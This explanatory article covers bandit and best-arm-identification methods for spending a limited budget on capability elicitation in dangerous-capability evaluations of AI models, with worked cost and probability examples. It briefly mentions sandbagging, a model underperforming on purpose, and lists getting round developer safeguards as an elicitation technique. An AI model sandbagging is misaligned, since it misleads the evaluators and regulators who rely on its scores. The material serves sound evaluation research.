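# Bandit and Bayesian optimization methods for allocating an AI evaluation budget

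## The problem: more configurations than runs to test them

Bandit methods and Bayesian optimization are procedures for deciding which of many options to test next when each test costs money and gives a noisy result. People have long used them for tasks like comparing medical treatments and tuning machine-learning systems. In AI evaluation, the options are ways of setting up a model before a test, and the evaluator wants the setup in which the model performs best. There can easily be thousands of setups but only enough money to test a few dozen well.

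The choice matters most in a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could, for instance, help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Developers and governments use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. An evaluator who tests a poor setup gets a score that is too low and can't tell this from the score alone.

### Capability elicitation

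Capability elicitation is the work done after training to get the best performance a model can give on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the usual techniques: writing prompts that get the model to plan, giving it tools such as a command line, taking several answers and keeping the best, and having copies of the model criticise each other. Evaluators also put the model inside a scaffold (some papers say harness), a program that manages its prompts, memory, tools and repeated calls. The institute's older *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds sampling settings, fine-tuning (extra training on relevant tasks) and ways round the developer's safeguards. A configuration is one complete choice of prompt, scaffold, tools, sampling settings and any fine-tuning recipe.

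Not every evaluation needs the best configuration. Someone buying a customer-service bot wants to know how it will typically behave. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities have to account for a motivated user who will try more than the default settings and needs only one configuration that works. The gains from better configurations are large, equivalent to five to twenty times more training compute according to research cited by the AI Security Institute. A success in a fair test shows that the model can do the task, but a failure shows only that the configurations tried so far did not work.

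European rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) now build on this. Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises both under-elicitation and sandbagging (a model underperforming on purpose). They must at least match the elicitation abilities of the relevant misusers, and the tools and scaffolds the model will have in ordinary use. They must also give their evaluation teams enough compute for re-runs and enough time, with at least 20 business days suggested for most cases. Signing is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

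Matching misusers' elicitation efforts is a demanding standard. The Code's appendix on elicitation doesn't quantify those efforts, but for attacks on the developer's own security, the Code elsewhere describes a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A group with those resources could instead search very widely for ways to elicit a model's capabilities. Developers' own safety frameworks generally give less precise guidance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 risk-management criteria and found a median score of 18 percent. Their commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what the company would do.

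### How much the configuration changes the result

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on the same tasks. GAIA is a benchmark of harmless general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. The first scaffold was ReAct, a standard loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool. The second split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. The third made the model write a full plan before using any tool. Five models were each meant to answer 139 questions three times under each scaffold, for a total of 6,255 runs, and 5,907 of those finished.

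The scaffold had the largest effect on Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 56 percent on the harder questions with ReAct and 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater. That comparison excludes runs spoiled by a software fault on the provider's side; if those runs count as failures, the gap between Opus's best and worst scaffolds is 14 points. GPT-5.5's scores varied much less, by 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones. Starace had predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but on the harder questions Opus, the strongest of the three Anthropic models, gained the most. The best scaffold also differed between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got the highest score of any model on the harder questions, 86 percent, with the plan-first scaffold, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 23 percent with it on the easier ones.

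The 28-point figure is flawed because ReAct ran with a different set of tools from the other two scaffolds, so the gap measures the loop and the tools together. This matters a lot to anyone studying scaffolds but less to an evaluator, who has to choose the tools too. Even the best scores may understate what these models can do, because Starace left their reasoning modes off.

*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "Starace also left the models' reasoning modes off, so even the best scores may sit below what these models can do."*

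The gap is similar in size for coding. Starace cites a 2025 forecast by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of the real software problems in SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2 percent with heavy elicitation.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured safety behaviour, such as bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), rather than capability. It tested six models on four benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. On average, ReAct and a scaffold with a built-in critic each lowered the safety score by 0.8 points, while a map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts for separate workers, lowered it by 7.3. Scaffolds explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in outcomes, but their effects differed widely between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered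 Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These model-specific results matter more than the averages to an evaluator, who tests a particular model.

Gringras also found that switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions moved scores by about 5 to 20 points, but the two formats were scored differently. A search that let the scoring vary could end up selecting the most lenient scoring method. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises evaluators to keep scoring the same even when they adapt prompts and settings to the model.

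### The size of the space, and a worked case

Starace's design needed 1,251 runs per model to compare three scaffolds. A real search has more to vary. Take 8 prompts, 5 scaffolds, 6 tools that can each be on or off, and 4 fine-tuning recipes. The configuration space, the set of all configurations the evaluator could test, then has

8 × 5 × 2⁶ × 4 = 10,240 members.

Testing 10,240 configurations once on each of 200 tasks takes 2,048,000 runs, where a run is one attempt by one configuration at one task. At $5 a run, that would cost $10.24 million. Testing each configuration at three temperature settings would triple the cost.

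Changing one thing at a time from a default would need only 21 configurations. That works if each change has the same effect regardless of the others. But a tool may help only in a scaffold that gives the model enough steps to use it, and a one-at-a-time search would never try that tool and scaffold together.

The following sections use a much smaller, invented example. An evaluator has cut the list to 64 configurations and has 200 tasks to test them on, again at $5 a run. Running every configuration on every task, the full grid, would take 12,800 runs and cost $64,000. The budget is $11,520, which covers 2,304 runs, or 18 percent of the grid.

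Sharing the budget equally among the 64 configurations gives each one 36 runs. If a configuration truly succeeds 30 percent of the time, the standard error of its measured success rate over 36 independent runs is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 36), or about 7.6 percentage points. A second configuration with a true rate of 40 percent would score lower than the first nearly one time in five.

The budget has to cover expert time as well as runs, because someone has to read transcripts, repair tools that keep failing and write better prompts. Starace notes that METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models. Suppose an hour of expert time costs $150, as much as 30 runs. Two 40-hour weeks then cost $12,000, more than the worked case has for all its runs.

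The AI Security Institute rations expert time by testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, and a worrying or surprising result triggers one to two weeks of work that includes manual elicitation. Full expert red teaming, in which specialists probe the model themselves, can take several weeks, and the specialists usually test each scenario only once. This approach is vulnerable to false negatives in the first tier, which can prevent the slower tiers from starting.

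### What the elicitation protocols cover

The AI Security Institute's protocol is a checklist for making elicitation experiments reproducible and comparable across its teams. Researchers set a suitable baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot. They keep test data from leaking into the elicitation work, and they report failures as well as successes so that colleagues don't repeat them. They also find and fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompt technique that might help. The Institute acknowledges that current methods transfer poorly across models and tasks, so last year's best configuration may not work well on a new model or task, and researchers have to search again.

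The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more specific advice about data. It recommends using a handful of items for exploration, 70 to 80 percent of the items for tuning, and 20 to 30 percent for the final evaluation, with no overlap. The items in the last group are held-out tasks, used only to score the configuration that the search selects. In the worked case, the search uses all 200 tasks, so the Network's proportions would require roughly 50 to 85 additional held-out tasks. Running the selected configuration once on each would add $250 to $425 to the cost. The guidance leaves agent evaluations largely to other documents, though the Network thinks many of the practices also apply to them. The guidance also leaves open what evaluators with little money should prioritize.

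### Four goals

"The most a model can do" has several meanings, and they call for different searches. Suppose three of the 64 configurations have these true success rates:

| Configuration | 100 cyber tasks | 100 biology tasks | All 200 tasks | Hardest cyber task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| B | 20% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| C | 16% | 8% | 12% | 2% |

An evaluator after the best average score wants A, and should spend runs on telling A from B. C can go early.

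If the question is whether the model can do the hardest task at all, only configuration C matters. Running C once on each of 36 randomly chosen tasks has less than a 0.5 percent chance of showing that success, because the hardest task will probably not be among them. Spending all 36 runs on that task raises the chance to 1 − 0.98³⁶, or 52 percent. Extreme-value bandits are methods for finding the highest single result rather than the highest average. Some reports already use a similar measure. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records pass@5 results in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, where a task counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

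A developer deciding which tools or fine-tuning access to restrict needs to identify every configuration above a danger threshold. If the threshold is 25 percent, A and B both qualify. For this purpose, the runs should go to configurations near 25 percent, regardless of rank.

The last goal is to cover many hazards, which means choosing configuration A for cyber and B for biology. The AI Security Institute has found that performance can vary greatly even between cyber domains, so a low score in one domain doesn't mean scores in the others will be low. Quality-diversity search suits this goal because it keeps the best configuration found for each kind of hazard.

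### Simple and cumulative regret

In the bandit literature an option is an arm and sampling it once is a pull, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Here an arm is a configuration and a pull is a run. Write μ(c) for the true average score of configuration c and μ* for the best such average. The gap of c is μ* − μ(c). If the evaluator uses configuration cₜ on run t and recommends ĉ after T runs, then

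cumulative regret = Σₜ (μ* − μ(cₜ)), summed over all T runs

simple regret = μ* − μ(ĉ).

In ordinary bandit problems, the goal is to minimize the total loss over all pulls. A doctor choosing between treatments during a trial cares about every patient, because each pull of a worse arm harms one. An evaluator pays $5 per run whether it succeeds or fails, and cares about how far the final configuration falls short of the best one available.

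Cumulative regret and simple regret can rank two strategies in opposite orders. Suppose the 64 configurations average 10 points below the best. One evaluator tries each configuration once, then uses the other 2,240 runs on one that is 2 points below the best. The cumulative regret is 6.4 + 44.8, or about 51 lost successes, and the simple regret is 2 points. Another evaluator divides the runs equally and happens to name the best configuration. The cumulative regret is then about 230 lost successes, but the simple regret is zero, which is the better result for this purpose.

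Simple regret in this form fits the first goal. When the evaluator is searching for any success, the loss is failing to find one when some configuration could have produced it. With a danger threshold, the loss is the number of configurations misclassified as above or below it. With several hazards, the evaluator has a separate shortfall for each.

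## Finding the best of a fixed set: best-arm identification

Best-arm identification is the part of bandit theory in which only the final recommendation counts. It suits an evaluator who has a fixed list of configurations and wants the one with the highest average score. The evaluator repeatedly picks a configuration, runs it on a task, and looks at the score, then names a winner.

Best-arm identification has a fixed-budget version and a fixed-confidence version. With a fixed budget, the evaluator has T runs and tries to maximize the chance of picking the best configuration. With fixed confidence, the evaluator sets an acceptable chance of error, say 5 percent, and tries to reach it in as few runs as possible. The worked case has a fixed budget of 2,304 runs, whereas a regulator who required developers to be 95 percent sure of their choice would be posing a fixed-confidence problem. Locatelli,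 Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, point out that results for one version don't generally carry over to the other. At the time, theorists understood the fixed-budget version less well.

### How hard a list is

The number of runs it takes to tell two configurations apart grows with one over the square of the gap between them. Halving the gap means four times as many runs. Audibert, Bubeck and Munos (2010), in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed that for a longer list these amounts add up. Their measure of difficulty is

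H₁ = Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ²

where Δᵢ is the gap of configuration i, and the best configuration counts with its lead over the runner-up. Finding the best one takes a number of runs of roughly this size, give or take a factor that grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

Suppose the 64 configurations of the worked case have these true success rates:

| True success rate | Configurations | Gap | 1/gap² | Contribution to H₁ |
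|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 1 | 0.05 (lead) | 400 | 400 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.05 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.10 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 40 | 0.20 | 25 | 1,000 |
| All | 64 | | | 4,600 |

The budget is half of 4,600, so the evaluator can't count on finding the single best configuration. Equal sharing does far worse because it gives the forty weak configurations as many runs as the four strong ones. Its difficulty is the number of configurations divided by the square of the smallest gap, here 64 × 400 = 25,600. Adaptive methods improve on this by moving runs away from the weak configurations. Audibert and colleagues note that with only two configurations, an equal split is already the best plan, so adaptive methods gain nothing.

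An evaluator who misses the best configuration may still choose one nearly as good. The simple regret is 5 points for choosing one of the three configurations at 25 percent and 20 points for choosing one of the forty at the bottom.

### Successive Rejects

Successive Rejects, which Audibert and colleagues introduced, drops one configuration at a time. For K configurations, first compute

L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

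The search then has K − 1 phases. In phase k, run every surviving configuration until each has had

nₖ = (T − K) / (L × (K + 1 − k)) runs in total, rounded up.

Then drop the one with the lowest average, choosing at random if several tie. The last survivor is the recommendation. For 64 configurations L is 4.24, and the budget of 2,304 runs works out like this:

| Configurations still in | Runs each has had by the end of that phase |
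|---:|---:|
| 64 | 9 |
| 32 | 17 |
| 16 | 33 |
| 8 | 66 |
| 4 | 132 |
| 2 | 264 |

The two finalists get 264 runs each, seven times what equal sharing would give them. The worked case has only 200 tasks, so the finalists would have to attempt some of them twice.

However, the method makes its first cuts on very little data, eliminating six configurations after nine runs each. The best configuration, which succeeds 30 percent of the time, has a 4 percent chance of failing all nine. But about 18 others will usually also have no successes, most of them from the bottom group, and the method breaks ties at random. The chance of losing the best configuration in those six cuts is therefore only a little over 1 percent. The harder decisions come later, when each remaining configuration has had more runs.

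Audibert and colleagues proved that

chance of error ≤ K(K − 1)/2 × exp(−(T − K) / (L × H₂)).

H₂ is the largest value obtained by sorting the gaps from smallest to largest and dividing each gap's position in the list by its square. In the worked case it is 24/0.10² = 2,400. The bound then comes to about 1,600, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering it to 5 percent would take about 108,000 runs, more than eight times the full grid. The formula still shows that the error shrinks exponentially as the budget grows, at a rate that depends on all the gaps and not just the smallest.

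No other rule can do much better than Successive Rejects on every list. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits, Pure Exploration* (Agnew and Kaftan, 2018), a set of lecture notes, quotes a later result that for any method there is some list where the chance of error is at least exp(−T/(log K × H₁)), where the sum H₁ leaves out the best arm. Typical performance is much better than the worst-case guarantee. Audibert and colleagues simulated lists of 4 to 30 arms with budgets close to H₁, and Successive Rejects made substantially fewer errors than equal sharing on every list.

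### UCB-E

Successive Rejects keeps running a configuration to the end of its phase even when it is hopelessly behind. UCB-E (upper confidence bound exploration), from the same paper, decides again after every run. It gives each configuration the index

Bᵢ = average score so far + √(a / number of runs so far)

and runs whichever has the highest index. The second term is a bonus for having had few runs, and the parameter a sets its size. At the end the evaluator recommends the configuration with the highest average.

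The theory recommends a = (25/36) × (T − K)/H₁, which is 0.34 in the worked case. A configuration with 12 successes in 36 runs then has an index of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. One with 2 successes in 8 runs has an index of 0.25 + 0.21 = 0.46, so it gets the next run despite its lower average.

However, this value of a depends on H₁, which the evaluator can't calculate without knowing the gaps. If a is too small, a good configuration with unlucky early results is never tried again. Audibert and colleagues give an example in which the best arm succeeds three times in four and every other arm always scores exactly one half. With a = 1, UCB-E permanently abandons the best arm if its first four trials fail, which happens in one search in 256. If a is very large, the method divides the budget equally among the arms. Audibert and colleagues also tried a version that re-estimates the difficulty as it runs.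 It beat Successive Rejects in all their simulations, but they couldn't prove a guarantee for it.

### Elimination by confidence interval

For fixed confidence the simplest method is Successive Elimination. Run every surviving configuration once, put an interval around each average, and drop any configuration whose interval lies wholly below another's. Repeat until one remains. Agnew and Kaftan use an interval that extends

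U = √(log(4t²K/δ) / 2t)

on either side of the average after t runs, where δ is the acceptable chance of error.

The t² widens the interval because an ordinary 95 percent interval is valid for only one look at the data. An evaluator who checks after every run has many chances to be misled by a lucky streak, and would eventually drop the best configuration by accident. With probability at least 1 − δ, the wider intervals hold for all K configurations at every check.

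That protection is expensive. With 64 configurations and δ at 5 percent, the confidence interval after 36 runs extends 47 points on either side, so a configuration would have to trail by 93 points to be dropped. Dropping one that trails by 20 points takes about 1,130 runs of each configuration, or about 72,000 runs in total. Those runs would cost $360,000 and eliminate only the bottom group. An evaluator with the worked case's budget therefore has to use a fixed-budget method, which gives no useful guarantee.

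### Every configuration above a threshold

Finding every configuration above a danger threshold is a separate bandit problem. Locatelli and colleagues compare the usual problem to a contest and this one to an exam. The distance that matters is now from each configuration's average to the pass mark τ:

Δᵢ = |μᵢ − τ| + ε.

The small margin ε is needed because no number of runs can establish whether a configuration passes if its true score is exactly at the threshold. Mistakes about configurations within ε of the threshold don't count.

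Their algorithm, APT, runs every configuration once. After that it always runs the one with the smallest value of

√(number of runs so far) × (|average so far − τ| + ε)

and at the end it returns every configuration with an average at or above τ. Take the three configurations from the earlier table, with overall success rates of 30, 28 and 12 percent, a threshold of 25 percent and a margin of 2 points. If each has had 36 runs and scored exactly its true rate, the values are 0.42, 0.30 and 0.90, so B goes next. In the long run B gets about twice as many runs as A and nine times as many as C.

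Unlike UCB-E, APT needs no estimate of the difficulty, and the evaluator can stop it at any time, which helps when a release date moves. Locatelli and colleagues proved that its error rate is close to the best possible, up to constants and for large enough budgets. They count a search as failed if it misclassifies even one configuration outside the margin. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, instead minimise the expected number of misclassified configurations, which suits a developer for whom five errors are worse than one.

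### Comparing configurations on the same tasks

All these methods assume that each run draws a fresh score. An evaluator can do better by choosing which tasks the configurations face.

Start with independent tasks. Configuration X succeeds 30 percent of the time and Y 25 percent. A single pass-or-fail run with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for X and 0.1875 for Y. After n runs each, the variance of the difference between their averages is (0.21 + 0.1875)/n. For the 5-point gap to equal two standard errors,

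0.05 = 2 × √(0.3975/n), so n = 636.

Now give both configurations the same n tasks and look at the difference in score on each one, D = X − Y. Its variance is

Var(D) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2ρ√(Var(X) × Var(Y))

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores across tasks. Some tasks are hard for everything and some are easy for everything, so ρ is usually positive, and that shared difficulty cancels in the subtraction. With ρ = 0.6,

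Var(D) = 0.3975 − 2 × 0.6 × √(0.21 × 0.1875) = 0.159,

and the same calculation gives n = 255. The cost of comparing this one pair falls from 1,272 runs, more than half the budget, to 510.

Of those 255 tasks, X alone would succeed on about 27 and Y alone on about 14. On the other 214, both would succeed or both would fail, so those tasks provide no evidence about which is better.

Two standard errors is also a modest standard, because if the true gap is exactly that size, half of all such experiments will show a smaller one. The worked case has only 200 tasks, and running X and Y once on each puts the gap at about 1.8 standard errors if the tasks are a sample from a wider set that the evaluator cares about. If only those 200 tasks matter, differences between tasks no longer add uncertainty, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the model giving different answers on different attempts.

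Successive Rejects can use pairing without extra evaluations by running all the remaining configurations on the same tasks in each phase. Pairing saves fewer evaluations when the configurations differ a lot, because a scaffold with a web browser and one with a debugger may succeed on different tasks.

### Tests on prompts and models

Two groups tried these methods on language models in 2024, both with harmless tasks. *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRIPLE, a framework that treats each prompt as an arm. One version uses successive halving, which drops half the list at a time. Another can drop a prompt after any run. The group divided 150 runs among 30 prompts on each of 12 tasks, such as counting objects and recognising rhymes. With GPT-3.5, the prompts chosen by these two versions scored on average a relative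 15 and 12 percent higher than those chosen by dividing the runs equally, and 5 and 3 percent higher than those chosen by the standard UCB rule, which aims at low cumulative regret.

The advantage shrank as the budget grew. At 10 runs per prompt the second version was still 9.7 percent ahead of equal sharing. At 30 all the methods did about equally well, because equal sharing could already find the best prompts in Shi and colleagues' experiments. Equal sharing isn't good enough in the worked case, even with 36 runs per configuration, because it can't reliably find the best configuration when the gaps are 5 points.

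Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, used complete grids of scores for 103 to 205 models or prompts. They revealed the scores to each algorithm one batch at a time and checked how soon it found the best model or prompt. Their benchmarks cover general instructions, school mathematics and everyday physical reasoning. UCB-E and a variant of it found a top performer with 5 to 15 percent of the grid. On one set of 153 models, the two algorithms needed 8 percent, while methods that chose at random needed 80 to 90 percent. Pairing alone did not make random selection efficient, since one of the random methods gave every model the same questions.

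These percentages come from much larger grids than the worked case's, so they are less encouraging for a budget of 18 percent than they look. The set of 153 models has an H₁ of 4,462, close to the worked case's 4,600, but 8 percent of its grid is about 9,850 runs, four times the worked case's budget. On the hardest set, 205 prompts for one model, H₁ was 107,445, and finding a top prompt every time took over 20 percent of the grid, or more than 150 runs per prompt. Prompts for the same model tend to score alike, which makes the best one hard to identify, and the candidates on an evaluator's list may well score alike too.

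UCB-E also had an advantage in this test that it would not have in a real search. Zhou and colleagues set a = 1 because it worked best across their datasets, but an evaluator has no completed grid to tune a on. They also found that choosing 128 runs at a time did significantly worse than choosing 32 or one. Agent evaluations can take hours per run, so evaluators will want large batches to save time, but these make the search less accurate.

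### Predicting the missing runs

The basic methods don't use results from one configuration to estimate how well another will perform. This wastes evaluations when two prompts differ by only a sentence, or when forty configurations have already failed the same task.

One remedy is to describe each configuration by its features. TRIPLE turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together. It then either groups the prompts and searches for the best group first, or trains a model to predict scores from the embeddings. Both approaches can search a list with more prompts than the budget allows runs. With 150 prompts and 100 runs on GPT-3.5, they did 38 and 45 percent better than an earlier bandit method that also used embeddings. *LinearAPT* (2024) also uses features, but to find which configurations score above a threshold, and it assumes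 that a configuration's average is a weighted sum of its features.

Zhou and colleagues use the scores already measured to predict the rest of the grid. If configurations and tasks follow a few common patterns, the grid is approximately low-rank, meaning that the score of configuration i on task j is roughly the product of a short list of numbers for i and a short list for j. In the simplest case, rank one, each list has a single number, and 64 + 200 − 1 = 263 scores from a noiseless 64 by 200 grid would be enough to fill in the other 12,537. Real scores are noisy, so their variant of UCB-E first tests a random 5 percent of the grid. It then fits 64 low-rank models, each with some of the data left out, and runs the tasks on which their predictions differ most. Compared with plain UCB-E, it needed about 10 percentage points less of the grid on the hard sets of prompts but did slightly worse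 on the easy ones.

Item-response models come from school testing. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, give prompt i a strength θᵢ and question j a difficulty βⱼ, and set

probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).

A prompt whose strength equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that falls short by 1 succeeds 27 percent of the time. The method, PromptEval, can also predict a prompt's strength from its features. On MMLU, a harmless multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it estimated the spread of scores across 100 prompts with only as many runs as it takes to fully test two. The median was easy to estimate, but the extremes usually took more runs. This is a drawback for elicitation, because the paper interprets the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt engineer could achieve. PromptEval was still better at picking a single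 prompt than TRIPLE's embedding model when both used the same features.

The simplest of these models describe each configuration's strength with one number, which implies that the stronger configuration is better on every task. Dangerous-capability tests can easily violate this assumption. In the earlier example, A does better on the cyber tasks and B on the biology tasks, so one number per configuration can't fit both results. Zhou and colleagues could have allowed for this with a higher rank, but rank one worked best in their tests because they had too little data to fit a higher one. An evaluator testing for several hazards should fit a separate model for each, or at least check the predictions against real runs before dropping any configuration.

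Later work has dealt with some of the risk. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) introduces PULSE, which uses low-rank predictions without biasing the averages. Good predictions narrow the confidence intervals, which remain valid even when predictions are poor. In tests with about 2,200 models, PULSE needed up to 46 percent fewer calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95 percent of the time. This reduction is smaller than the headline figures from 2024, but it is measured against a good method instead of a full grid.

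*Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) addresses cases where grading is the expensive part. Its method chooses which questions to have graded, starting with those on which the models disagree most. Across 23 datasets, including harmless summarising and translation tasks, it found the best model with 15 to 82 percent fewer labels than the strongest competing method. This could help where biologists have to mark the answers by hand, though the evaluator still pays for the runs. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) addresses the cost of evaluation directly. In the worked case, every run costs $5, but in practice a scaffold that calls the model three times per step costs more than one that calls it once.

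### Where an evaluation breaks the assumptions

The guarantees above assume independent runs. Cyber tasks often come in families that share a target system or a trick, and a configuration that misses the trick fails the whole family. If 36 runs cover six families of six tasks, and results within a family correlate at 0.3, the runs carry as much information as 36/(1 + 5 × 0.3), or about 14, independent runs. Faults in the testing system also make runs dependent. A provider's outage, like the software fault in Starace's study, can spoil all nine of a configuration's first runs, and Successive Rejects never brings back a configuration it has dropped. Reading the transcripts before each cut takes little effort and can catch such faults.

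They also require each arm's average score to stay constant. If an expert repairs a broken tool halfway through, averaging the earlier scores with the new ones understates what the repaired version can do. It is safest to enter the repaired version as a new arm with no history. If the developer updates the model during the test, every arm's earlier scores become outdated.

But the list of prompts is rarely final during elicitation, because experts write new ones after seeing how the old ones failed. Successive Rejects sets the length of its phases from the number of configurations at the start, so configurations added later don't fit into its schedule. Zhou and colleagues name the fixed grid as a limitation of their methods, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave a changing set of prompts to future work.

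Finding the best configuration is hardest when success rates are near zero, which is common when tasks are at the edge of what a model can do. Suppose the best configuration succeeds 1 percent of the time and the other 63 never do. It has a 91 percent chance of failing all nine of its first runs, so the early cuts are close to random. After 36 runs, the chance that it has never succeeded is still 70 percent. The evaluator needs about 300 runs per configuration for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, or 19,200 runs and $96,000 for the whole list. The prediction models don't help, because there is no pattern to learn from when every run fails. An item-response model without features can't even assign a finite strength to a configuration that has never succeeded.

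The published results don't test this case well. Shi and colleagues ran 47 tasks, but the 12 they feature exclude those on which every prompt scored close to zero. The threshold question is much easier to answer in this case. A configuration with a true success rate of 25 percent would fail 36 independent runs in a row about three times in 100,000, so an evaluator can quickly rule out a rate that high. Finding the one configuration that works 1 percent of the time requires either many more runs or a score that gives credit for partial progress.

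## Dropping weak configurations early: successive halving and Hyperband

Successive Rejects needs 63 cuts to reduce the worked case's 64 configurations to one. Successive halving drops half the remaining configurations at each cut, so it needs only six. An evaluator then has six points at which to pause, read transcripts and look for faults, instead of 63. But the first cut comes after fewer runs and removes 32 configurations at once.

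### Six rounds on the worked case

Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, took successive halving from earlier bandit theory and used it to tune machine-learning models. With n configurations it has log₂ n rounds, rounded up, and each round gets an equal share of the budget. A round has three steps:

1. Divide the round's runs equally among the surviving configurations.
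2. Rank those configurations by their average score over all their runs so far.
3. Keep the better half.

In the worked case that means six rounds of 384 runs:

| Round | Configurations | Further runs each | Total runs each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 64 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 32 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 24 | 42 |
| 4 | 8 | 48 | 90 |
| 5 | 4 | 96 | 186 |
| 6 | 2 | 192 | 378 |

The two finalists end with 378 runs each, compared with 264 under Successive Rejects. If their true success rates are 30 and 25 percent, the better one scores higher about 94 percent of the time.

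Successive halving goes wrong in the first round. The best configuration, which succeeds 30 percent of the time, fails all six of its runs in 12 percent of searches. About 36 of the other 63 will usually have at least one success, more than enough to fill the 32 places, so a configuration with none is almost always dropped. A configuration with one success may still lose a tie. Altogether, the first cut removes the best configuration in about 18 percent of searches. Successive Rejects gives each configuration 16 runs before its list gets down to 32. Losing the best configuration usually causes no more than 5 percentage points of simple regret, because three others succeed 25 percent of the time and the first cut removes all four in well under 1 percent of searches.

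Successive halving is less reliable when successes are rare. Suppose only one of the 64 configurations ever succeeds, and it does so 10 percent of the time. It has a 53 percent chance of failing all of its first six runs, which would leave every configuration tied at zero and make the first cut random. Over all six rounds, successive halving chooses it about 70 percent of the time, while equal sharing, with 36 runs each, finds it 98 percent of the time. Giving every configuration 18 runs before the first cut would lower the chance of seeing no successes from 53 percent to 15 percent, but that takes 1,152 runs, half the budget.

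Dropping options after very little data can still work when most of them score above zero. In the harmless prompt tests by Shi and colleagues, it beat dividing the runs equally, even though a budget of 150 runs for 30 prompts allowed only one run per prompt before the first cut.

In *Efficient and Generalizable Tuning Strategies for Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, Coullon, South and Nemeth (2021) used successive halving to tune statistical sampling algorithms and proved an upper limit on the probability of dropping the best option. The limit rises with the variance of the scores and with H₂, the difficulty measure that also appears in the guarantee for Successive Rejects. If their formula carried over to pass-or-fail runs, it would give a limit of about 13 for the worked case, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

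### Scores that only have to converge

So far we have treated each run as a random draw with a fixed success rate. This doesn't fit a model halfway through fine-tuning, whose score is still changing. Jamieson and Talwalkar analysed this case, which they call non-stochastic. They assume that each configuration's score eventually settles at a final value and that the search's choices don't alter the scores. The score can rise and fall before then, and the speed at which it settles can be unknown.

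The analysis of successive halving and Hyperband depends on an envelope around each score curve. The envelope γ(t) limits how far a score can be from its final value after t units of some resource, such as training steps. It can narrow as t grows but never widen. If two configurations have final scores 5 points apart, their order is certain once both scores are less than 2.5 points from their final values. Before that, the weaker one may be ahead. A search therefore needs more of the resource when the envelopes are wide or the gaps between final scores are small.

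Number the configurations from best to worst, with Δᵢ the gap of configuration i. Let t(x) be the number of units it takes for the widest envelope on the list to narrow to x. Successive halving is then certain to return the best configuration if the budget exceeds

2 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ × maxᵢ [ i × (1 + t(Δᵢ/2)) ],

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounded up. Equal sharing needs

n × t(Δ₂/2),

and Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that with any less there are score curves on which it fails. Equal sharing has to give every configuration enough resource to settle the closest contest. Successive halving can drop the easy cases sooner, but pays for it with the factor in front.

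That factor matters on a short list. If the gaps are those of the worked case and every score after t units is within 1/t of its final value, the envelope takes 40 units to narrow to 2.5 points, 20 for 5 points and 10 for 10 points. The largest term in the first formula comes from the last configuration on the list, 64 × 11 = 704, so the sufficient budget is 12 × 704 = 8,448 units. Equal sharing needs only 64 × 40 = 2,560. Successive halving may succeed with much less than 8,448, but the theorem gives no reason to prefer it here.

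Successive halving does better on long lists of configurations with evenly spread scores. In Jamieson and Talwalkar's example of such a list, equal sharing needs about n/(4 log₂ n) times the budget of successive halving, where n is the number of configurations. That factor is 2.7 for 64 configurations and 25 for 1,000.

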